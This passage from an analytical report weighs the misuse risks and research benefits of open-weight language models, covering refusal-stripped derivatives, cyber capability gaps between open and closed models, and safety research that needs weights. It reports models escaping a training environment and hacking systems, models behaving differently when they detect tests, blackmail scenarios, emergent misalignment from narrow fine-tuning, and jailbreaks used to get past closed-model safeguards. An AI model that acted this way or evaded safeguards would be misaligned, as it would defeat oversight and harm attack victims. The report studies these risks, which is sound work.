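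Laufer and colleagues also compared the labels and descriptions people give models. Models in the same family resembled each other more than unrelated models did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like their parent, because people tended to make the same kinds of change. For example, derivatives drifted towards English and shorter documentation. If behaviour follows the same pattern, derivatives shift average behaviour at least as much as they widen its range. The labels and descriptions can't show whether it does, since two models with nearly identical descriptions may respond very differently to a dangerous request.

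Several groups have counted the derivatives that interest critics most, those that people advertise as unrestricted. The counts depend heavily on the definition.

| Study | Found on Hugging Face | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 repositories, up to September 2025 | Models whose names or descriptions contain words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models | Altered models, and models that never had safety training |
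| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, January 2024 to March 2026 | Models that an AI classifier judged to have had their refusals removed on purpose |

None of these counts is exact. Some role-play models probably still refuse dangerous requests, and 10a Labs did not check its classifier's judgements against human ones. But all three studies found thousands of models, and the number is growing. 10a Labs estimates that people produced about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

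It is harder to establish how much people use these models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The repositories made up less than half a per cent of the models on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found 25 unrestricted models with over a million downloads each, but the most popular, with 19 million, was an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral that had no safety training to remove. Download counts also include repeat downloads by the same person and miss copies shared elsewhere.

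10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend one of these models. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. The rest were chatbots, document tools and other programs that could be used for malicious or legitimate purposes. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, when unrestricted models became easier to install, several months before the jump in new models. So the number of derivatives is a poor guide to how much people use them.

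The best evidence on safety scores comes from Sokhansanj, who tested 20 models modified to remove safeguards and five unmodified models on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance varied about as much within each group, with standard deviations of 11.4 and 12.0 points. Removing safeguards therefore greatly raised average compliance but did not make the modified models differ more from one another.

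The spread is wider because both kinds of model are in use. How much wider depends on the share of use that is on modified models, which nobody knows. If half of all use were on models like the modified group and the rest on models like the unmodified group, the standard deviation across all use would be about 33 points. If only 1% were on modified models, it would be about 13, hardly more than for the unmodified models alone.

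These figures don't compare derivatives with their own parents. Sokhansanj chose the 20 models to cover different families and sizes, and the five unmodified models already varied a lot in how often they complied, with one accepting 39% of the unsafe requests. Compliance also doesn't always mean harm, because a model may agree to help with a crime but give useless advice.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's safety unintentionally. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report, warns that standard tests often miss the damage. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical derivatives with their parent models on how safely they would control a robotic health attendant. It found that the UltraMedical models were safer than their parents, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. In the MedGemma family, the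 effect depended on the model's size. Overall, medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit. People with similar aims moved safety in both directions, which is what a wider spread within a release would look like.

That is still only a few model families in one profession. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) draws on a census of models on Hugging Face, but its main test covers just 14 small models, including the originals, and its selection favours derivatives whose makers wrote about fine-tuning or safety. None of these studies tested a random sample of one model's derivatives. There is good evidence that derivatives vary, but little on how much their safety varies, and very little about the largest models.

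### Hardware, hosting companies and theft

The largest open-weight models are expensive to run and more expensive to alter. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk from these models among well-resourced groups. GLM-5.3 was downloaded 410,074 times in a month from Hugging Face, but its page there lists only 37 compressed copies and three fine-tuned versions. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, while the most common size among the unrestricted models in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion, which is small enough to fit on a good gaming graphics card.

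Cost stops fewer people from running a model than from training one. A blog post by the IT firm Noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, mentions software that runs GLM-5.2 in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed. This method is slow, but someone who wants only a few answers may not mind.

Most users of large models rely on hosting companies, which can restore some of the control that the developer gave up. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one unrestricted model among the 529 on OpenRouter. But hosting companies set their own rules, and 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned an unrestricted model and sells access to several others. If a host closes a customer's account, the customer can also move to another host or, with enough money, run the model on a private machine.

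Developers don't fully control closed models either. Tse and colleagues note that some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the company's own service, which can override the model's refusals. Weights can also be stolen, or leaked as those of Meta's LLaMA were, and the developer then has no more control over those copies than if it had published them. But a thief may keep the weights private, and the developer can still monitor and update its own service. If a closed model had a 10% chance of leaking to the public, publishing it would raise the chance of public access by 90 percentage points instead of 100.

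## How much extra danger do today's open models create?

Publishing a model that would probably leak anyway adds less access than it seems to, and a release can likewise add less harm than it seems to. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year with older tools, 130 if they could also use closed models, and 150 if they had an open-weight model too. Even if they used the open-weight model in most of the 150 attacks, its release would have added only 20. Those 20 attacks represent the release's marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what closed models and older technology already allow.

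### What researchers could show in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues argued that nobody could settle the dispute over misuse without a comparison of this kind. They adapted six steps from computer security:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
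4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk in spite of those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse threats, from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. The studies could still be right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it.

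Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models for two threats. They judged it low for software that searches programs for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open one. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but anyone could fine-tune an open image model on pictures of a particular person, and others could then use the result without any skill. Many of these models could run on a phone.

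The low estimate for hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions look less safe now. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview on some tests. Even Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that this worry is more concrete than the fears about GPT-4 were.

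Comparing each open model only with the previous one can hide a large total increase in attacks. If each of five releases raised the number of attacks by 5% over the previous level, every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little, but together they would raise attacks by 28%. A developer can assess a single release this way, but a government deciding whether to allow open releases at all needs to compare a world that has them with one that doesn't.

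### How far behind are open models at hacking?

In its July 2026 study, AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, two open-weight models that were candidates for the most capable at hacking when they came out. It looked for closed models that performed about as well. The capability gap is the time between each open model's release and the release of the closed model it matched.

One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were for a technical person who knew little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and eight for an expert with over ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well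 as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, which required them to plan and carry out a long series of steps on their own. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

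The two kinds of test together gave a gap of 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. The network results also don't show why a model stopped where it did. It may have been unable to hack the next computer, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

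The open models were also cheaper at list prices.

| Open model and closed comparison | Average cost of a narrow task | Cost of one network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

The task costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker could run 71 network attacks with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. The extra attempts help if a model fails partly through bad luck, but not if it can't do the next step.

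AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. But its test networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones, since they have no active defenders or security software and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that the gap could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

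### What defenders can do with a few months

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, their developers can restrict who uses it, and trusted defenders can look for flaws before criminals have an equally good model without the same safeguards. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

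But a vulnerability stays dangerous until somebody fixes it. Suppose defenders find a batch of flaws on the day a closed model comes out, then fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. If an equally capable open model arrives after ten months, 10% of the flaws remain unfixed. If it arrives after seven months, 20% remain, and after four months, 40%. On these made-up numbers, cutting the gap between the closed and open models from ten months to four would quadruple the number of known flaws attackers could still use.

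A security fix protects users only after they receive the update. With open-source software such as the Firefox browser, the fix can become public before the updated program reaches users, and an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but the model makes it cheaper and lets more people do it. Software makers can respond by sending out updates sooner, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

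Preparation time also helps some defenders more than others. A large software company in a programme like Glasswing can use it to repair its own products, while a small hospital mostly has to wait for its suppliers' fixes and install them. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could restrict strong hacking tools to well-meaning users, and argued that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That conclusion goes too far if the gap still gives defenders several months, because they can fix a lot of software in that time.

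### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and largely agreed with AISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a gap of four months, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose.

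Those ten tasks came from ExploitBench, a public test that Carnegie Mellon researchers built around 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, a model scores points for every milestone it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to making the target run any code the attacker likes. The two governments' institutes used the same test in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, which they published four days before Moonshot released the weights.

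| Model | Availability | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21% (CAISI), 24% (joint assessment) |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% |

Kimi K3's scores look fairly close to those of the closed models, but they include credit for partial progress. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did not reach the final and most dangerous milestone on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. An attack that stops one milestone short may be useless to a criminal. Average scores can therefore rise for months while the danger barely changes, and the danger can then increase quickly once models start to complete attacks.

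On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed every step in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. If one in ten is Kimi K3's true success rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries, though in a real company the first failed attempts might well alert somebody. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

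In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published about a month after Kimi K3's, built working browser exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack the browser) in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. The Spanish-language blog of the hosting company Donweb reports these figures in *GLM-5.3*. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards did far less to prevent misuse than those on Anthropic's models.

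Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells closed models that compete with the cheaper GLM-5.3, and customers or governments that think open models are dangerous may favour closed ones. OpenAI has the same interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

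But other organisations also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular gave it thirteen attack scenarios based partly on real incidents, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code. That agrees with Z.ai's own announcement, although Z.ai has an interest in making its model look impressive.

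The remaining gap between open and closed models depends on the skill. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a similar pattern in Z.ai's comparison with Anthropic's Mythos 5, where GLM-5.3 was about level at finding flaws but well behind at building exploits. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them, so this is a fairly good combination for an open model. It may not last, since Z.ai's post-training improved both skills.

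In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined several hacking tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Open models may therefore be further behind in hacking than in general ability, where Raschka estimated a gap of about three months. Barry and AISI used different tests, so comparing their results does not show that the gap in hacking has widened since July. A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in danger. When progress is slow, a model six months behind is almost as capable as the leader, but Kimi K3 was only a few months behind Mythos Preview and could not complete any browser exploits in the joint assessment.

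### Why test scores don't measure marginal risk

The institutes switched off the safeguards on the closed models' services before comparing the models' abilities. That is sensible for measuring the gap, but most criminals can't switch the safeguards off. If a closed model's safeguards stopped every attack, the model would be no help to attackers, so even a much less capable open model would add danger. An open model would have to be better or cheaper to add danger when compared with a closed model whose safeguards stopped no attacks. The marginal risk is between these extremes and depends on how well the safeguards work, which differs between companies and changes over time.

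Criminals can get around the controls on closed models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes a trade in stolen access keys and in jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. An analyst it quotes pointed out that someone with GLM-5.2 no longer needs to buy them. So in addition to whatever ability it provides, the open model saves a criminal some money and removes the risk that a company will notice and close the account.

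Some tests may also overstate what models can do in the real world. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's examination of how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the original can find a planted flaw partly by spotting the difference, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this matters more for judging absolute danger than for measuring the gap between open and closed models.

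Attackers' own skill also limits the danger. One researcher told Axios that many of the AI-written attack programs found in use by June 2026 weren't very good, because criminals' skill with AI had not caught up with their ambitions. Better models may make that skill less important. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack without help between steps.

### Biological weapons

There is much less public evidence about biology. Two experiments in early 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with using the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite these experiments and add that information may not be the main obstacle.

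Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested a worst case by training the model further, as a well-funded attacker would, to make it as capable as possible in biology. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high biological risk. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models of the time, but not substantially more.

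The comparison with other open models is more informative about marginal risk than the comparison with o3. A model weaker than o3 could still help an attacker whom o3's safeguards would stop, but not one who already has an equally good open model. Although OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it, the test was demanding.

OpenAI's result is sixteen months old, and much stronger open-weight models have appeared since, so it is weak evidence about newer models such as Kimi K3. In 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though fewer than other Chinese models. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its finding is about the model's safeguards, not its knowledge of biology. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

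Uncertainty about biological risk matters to the high-variance argument because an engineered pandemic could outweigh many ordinary benefits. Researchers can compare models' hacking abilities on dozens of realistic tasks and then watch for attacks, but they have to use safer, less direct tests for biology, and everyone hopes there will never be real cases to check those tests against.

### Harm outside the laboratory

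The clearest harm from open models so far comes from image generators. Kapoor and colleagues describe several incidents before 2024 in which people used open models to make fake sexual images of real people, and they consider this harm demonstrated. They also warn that AI-made images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police. These harms are serious and affect many victims, but they don't depend on the most advanced models, and withholding the next language model wouldn't remove the image models people already have.

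There are fewer documented cases of hacking with open-weight language models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write the commands it ran on infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. The following month the security company ESET announced it had discovered ransomware that used gpt-oss, but the ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. 10a Labs' count of 411 explicitly malicious applications shows that people build criminal tools on open models, but it doesn't measure how often those tools succeed.

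The best-documented cases of serious misuse involve closed models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them. These attackers got past the safeguards of a company that takes misuse seriously, so the baseline risk of misuse with closed models is clearly not zero.

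These cases can't show that closed models are misused more often, because Anthropic found them by monitoring its own customers. Suppose criminals carried out 100 serious attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. If investigators identified the model in 20% of the closed cases but only 2% of the open ones, the public record would contain 20 attacks with closed models and 2 with open ones. The Ukrainian case partly fits this pattern, since the malware sent its requests over the internet to a hosted copy of Qwen, which left more evidence than a private copy would have.

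GLM-5.3 is an early real-world test of how much danger open models add. By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert argued that this weakened the case for banning open models, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*.

The lack of reported attacks traced to GLM-5.3 weakens the case that it is causing serious attacks, but not by much. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that it was. If so, there might have been a 30% chance that somebody would publicly trace an attack to the model within the first month or so. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 50% to 41%. A year of silence would be stronger evidence, particularly if investigators got better at recognising which model an attacker had used. The lack of reports is better evidence against a sudden wave of very damaging attacks, which people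 would notice even if they couldn't identify the model.

Closed models have also caused harm without anyone intending it. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was training broke out of their training environment and hacked some of the company's own systems and then Hugging Face, according to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*. Lawfare reported that OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for its tests, and that security specialists questioned whether the models had escaped by themselves. The incident was an accident, so it doesn't count as misuse, but it happened before OpenAI had released the models to anyone. Axios reported that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the breach.

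## Do open models speed up safety research?

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach is a small example of a larger benefit that supporters of open models claim. They say people outside the big AI companies need open models to work out how to make AI safe. Most of the research they have in mind is alignment research, which mainly aims to prevent loss of control. If open models speed up that research, releasing one could lower the tail risk of losing control even while it raises the risk from misuse.

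### The case for release in 2021 and 2023

In 2021, while building its open equivalent of GPT-3, EleutherAI argued that some important safety research was possible only with a large trained model, which researchers without much money had no access to. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs the weights. Small models were not always adequate substitutes, because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, became noticeable only at larger scales. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It wanted people to do the research before more dangerous models arrived.

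EleutherAI also thought secrecy would achieve little. It believed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple the model was to build. Well-funded groups could copy it, and several already had. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. Whether it was futile depends on who those actors were, because amateurs, unlike governments, could not train their own GPT-3.

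The group did rule out releasing a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Kimi K3 is about 360 times smaller than that. It is only about 16 times the size of GPT-3 but can do far more, so a limit based on size would have missed most of the progress since 2021.

By late 2023, Meta's Llama models had given outsiders much more to work with. Supporters of open models in the alignment community expected alignment to come more from practical trial and error than from a theoretical breakthrough, so they thought it mattered how many people could study the inner workings of models. They argued that even the largest labs had perhaps 50 people each working on interpretability and alignment, while universities and hobbyists had far more people and more varied ideas than the labs, which followed each other's work closely.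 They also argued that a ban on open models starting in 2019 would have prevented almost all the recent interpretability work on language models.

They also argued that a ban would slow safety research more than it slowed progress in AI capabilities. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, and outsiders can build most products using a closed model's service. Alignment research has less funding and more often needs access to the weights.

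This case depended on open models trailing the leading labs by a significant margin. Its supporters expected to change their minds if open models began to lead, or if somebody released agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet on their own. By December 2026 open models still weren't leading, but the margin was down to a few months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) judged that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed the best closed models, and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to do well on popular tests.

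A smaller gap between open models and the leading closed ones makes outsiders' safety research more relevant, but it also makes each release more dangerous. Tse and colleagues left loss of control, such as agents escaping, out of their risk framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But Z.ai, which publishes its own model weights, helped write the framework, and agents capable of escaping are too new for the lack of evidence to mean much.

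### What researchers do with weights

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can use them to find out how the model represents something like honesty. They run it on honest and dishonest examples, average the activations for each kind, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activations on honest text) − (average activations on dishonest text)

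The result, v, is called a steering vector. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model is running should make the model more honest, and subtracting it should make the model less honest. If behaviour changes as expected, that is evidence that v affects honesty rather than merely correlating with it. Researchers can't run this test if they see only the model's answers, because it requires changing the activations.

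*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogued 1,026 findings about models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Most findings rested on correlations, for both open and closed models. But most of the findings that came from changing something inside a model used open ones.

Researchers also retrain open models to give them a known fault, then check whether their methods can detect or repair it. They call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but with restrictions. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes OpenAI's service, which accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and reported only a few measures of progress. Customers could not see what had changed inside the model.

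Scientists also need to repeat each other's experiments, and companies often change or retire closed models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published between 2018 and June 2026. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that the company had since shut down or marked for retirement, and 34.3% used one that was already gone. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these companies was gone, so nobody could rerun that part of the work through an official service. Published weights stay the same as long as somebody keeps a copy. Researchers can use them to repeat experiments on the model, but they need the training data to repeat the training that produced it.

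### Building a fault in order to study it

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, it may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove this fault or only hide it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

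They then mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and trained GPT-4.1 on the mixture. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 2.1% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 31.2% when they instructed the model to format its answers like code. Further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the misalignment. A developer could easily miss it, because the model looks safe until a prompt resembles the bad training data.

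This important result didn't depend on open weights. Dubiński and colleagues did most of the work on closed models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then repeated the mixing experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, and showed that the problem was not limited to OpenAI's models.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) needed access to a model's weights. Its researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then tried two ways of repairing the damage with a steering vector for honesty that they had taken from the model before fine-tuning.

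| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Score on an honesty test |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0% | 56.3% |
| After retraining on risky financial advice | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| With steering, first method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| With steering, second method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

Steering removed 40% to 50% of the misaligned answers and made the model more honest than it was before retraining. An honesty vector from the original model still worked in the retrained one, so retraining had apparently not changed how the model represents honesty. But even in the best case, about a fifth of the answers remained misaligned.

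Researchers who have both the original and the altered version of a model can also look for signs of what the altered one was taught. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 33 altered models built from seven open ones. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The training left clear traces in the models' activations, which an auditor could use to find out what a model's maker had taught it.

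Derivatives of open models that other people have published also help safety research, even though their variety worries critics. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 99 public derivatives of one model, Qwen3-14B, as ready-made training material.

### Checking a company's own method

Open weights also let outsiders test methods that companies use on closed models. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to act differently during tests, then used a steering vector to make it act as if nobody were testing it. Anthropic has used a similar technique in audits of its own models.

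The UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on the open-weight model GLM-5, in a simulated scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that steering vectors unrelated to testing, including one about where to place books, changed the blackmail rate just as much as the intended ones. If almost any steering vector of that size changes how a model behaves, the change doesn't show that the model had been hiding something.

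Anthropic, by contrast, had found that random control vectors had much smaller effects on its Claude model than the most effective test-related vector, according to a passage from its report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The two models may differ, or the teams may have chosen different kinds of control. Outsiders can rerun the experiment on GLM-5, but only Anthropic and those it gives access can rerun it on Claude.

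### How many studies depend on open weights?

The available counts mostly cover research in general, so they give only a rough idea of how much safety research needs open weights. Miller and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that needed the weights in some way. Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67% of these papers and examined a model's internals in 27%. Of the eight broad uses they identified, five were impossible without weights, and two were possible only in a limited form. Researchers who studied closed models almost always only prompted them. The 258 papers came from a search for work that needed weights, so they don't show what share of all research needs them.

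*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work on understanding models made up 32.5% of safety papers in 2025, down from 55.9% in 2020. Most of that work requires access to a model's internals, so perhaps roughly a third of safety papers depend on weights of some kind. The share that depends on open models could be lower, because some researchers use their employer's models or train tiny ones themselves, or higher, because many studies of attacks and defences also need weights.

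There is better evidence that most safety papers come from outside the leading companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted about 2,300 safety papers. Google DeepMind had an author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most about 10% of the total. In 2026 only 150 of 954 papers had a dedicated safety organisation or funder behind them, so most of the growth in safety papers came from elsewhere.

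But a company may publish only part of its safety work, and some papers matter much more than others. A participant in the discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* rejected paper counts as a measure but still guessed that outsiders had probably contributed more to safety in total.

The advantage of having more people may also shrink. An April issue of Import AI (2026) describes AI agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents outperformed human researchers, two of whom had spent a week refining the best earlier methods. If agents come to do much of this research, computing power will matter more than the number of researchers, and large companies have far more computing power than universities.

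### Would small models be enough?

In 2025 a reader challenged a central assumption of Greenblatt's essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, which weighs the research benefits of open models against the deaths they might cause. The reader had found little sign that safety researchers used the full DeepSeek V3 or R1, among the most capable open-weight models of the time. They used much smaller models with 8 or 32 billion weights. If small models are enough, developers could publish those and keep the largest ones closed, which would allow most of the research with less danger. Someone pointed out in reply that people did use Llama models with 70 billion weights, and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones.

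That prediction has partly come true. Dubiński and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, and the UK institute used GLM-5. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) examined the written reasoning of 15 open-weight models. Five of them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, had between 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights. Safety researchers now do more work with the largest open models, though reading a model's written reasoning doesn't require changing its weights or looking inside it.

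Most research still uses small models. In the papers that Dong and colleagues examined, models with 7 or 8 billion weights made up 44% of the mentions of open models of known size. Use of models with more than 70 billion was concentrated in fewer institutions. Cost is one reason. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that creating one misaligned model took 20 to 75 minutes on a single processor, which would cost less than $4 at a rental price of $3 an hour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) repeated each training run five times for models with 7 to 20 billion weights but, because of the cost, did only one run at 70 billion, which isn't enough to show how much the result depends on luck.

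Small models are enough for studying faults that also appear in large ones, such as emergent misalignment. They are less useful for studying behaviour that requires more ability, such as recognising a cleverly disguised test. An 8-billion-parameter model may behave the same way in and out of a test simply because it can't distinguish the two. The newest large releases therefore probably add less to safety research than their supporters suggest, but they still allow some research on these abilities that small models can't support.

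### The same access makes models more capable

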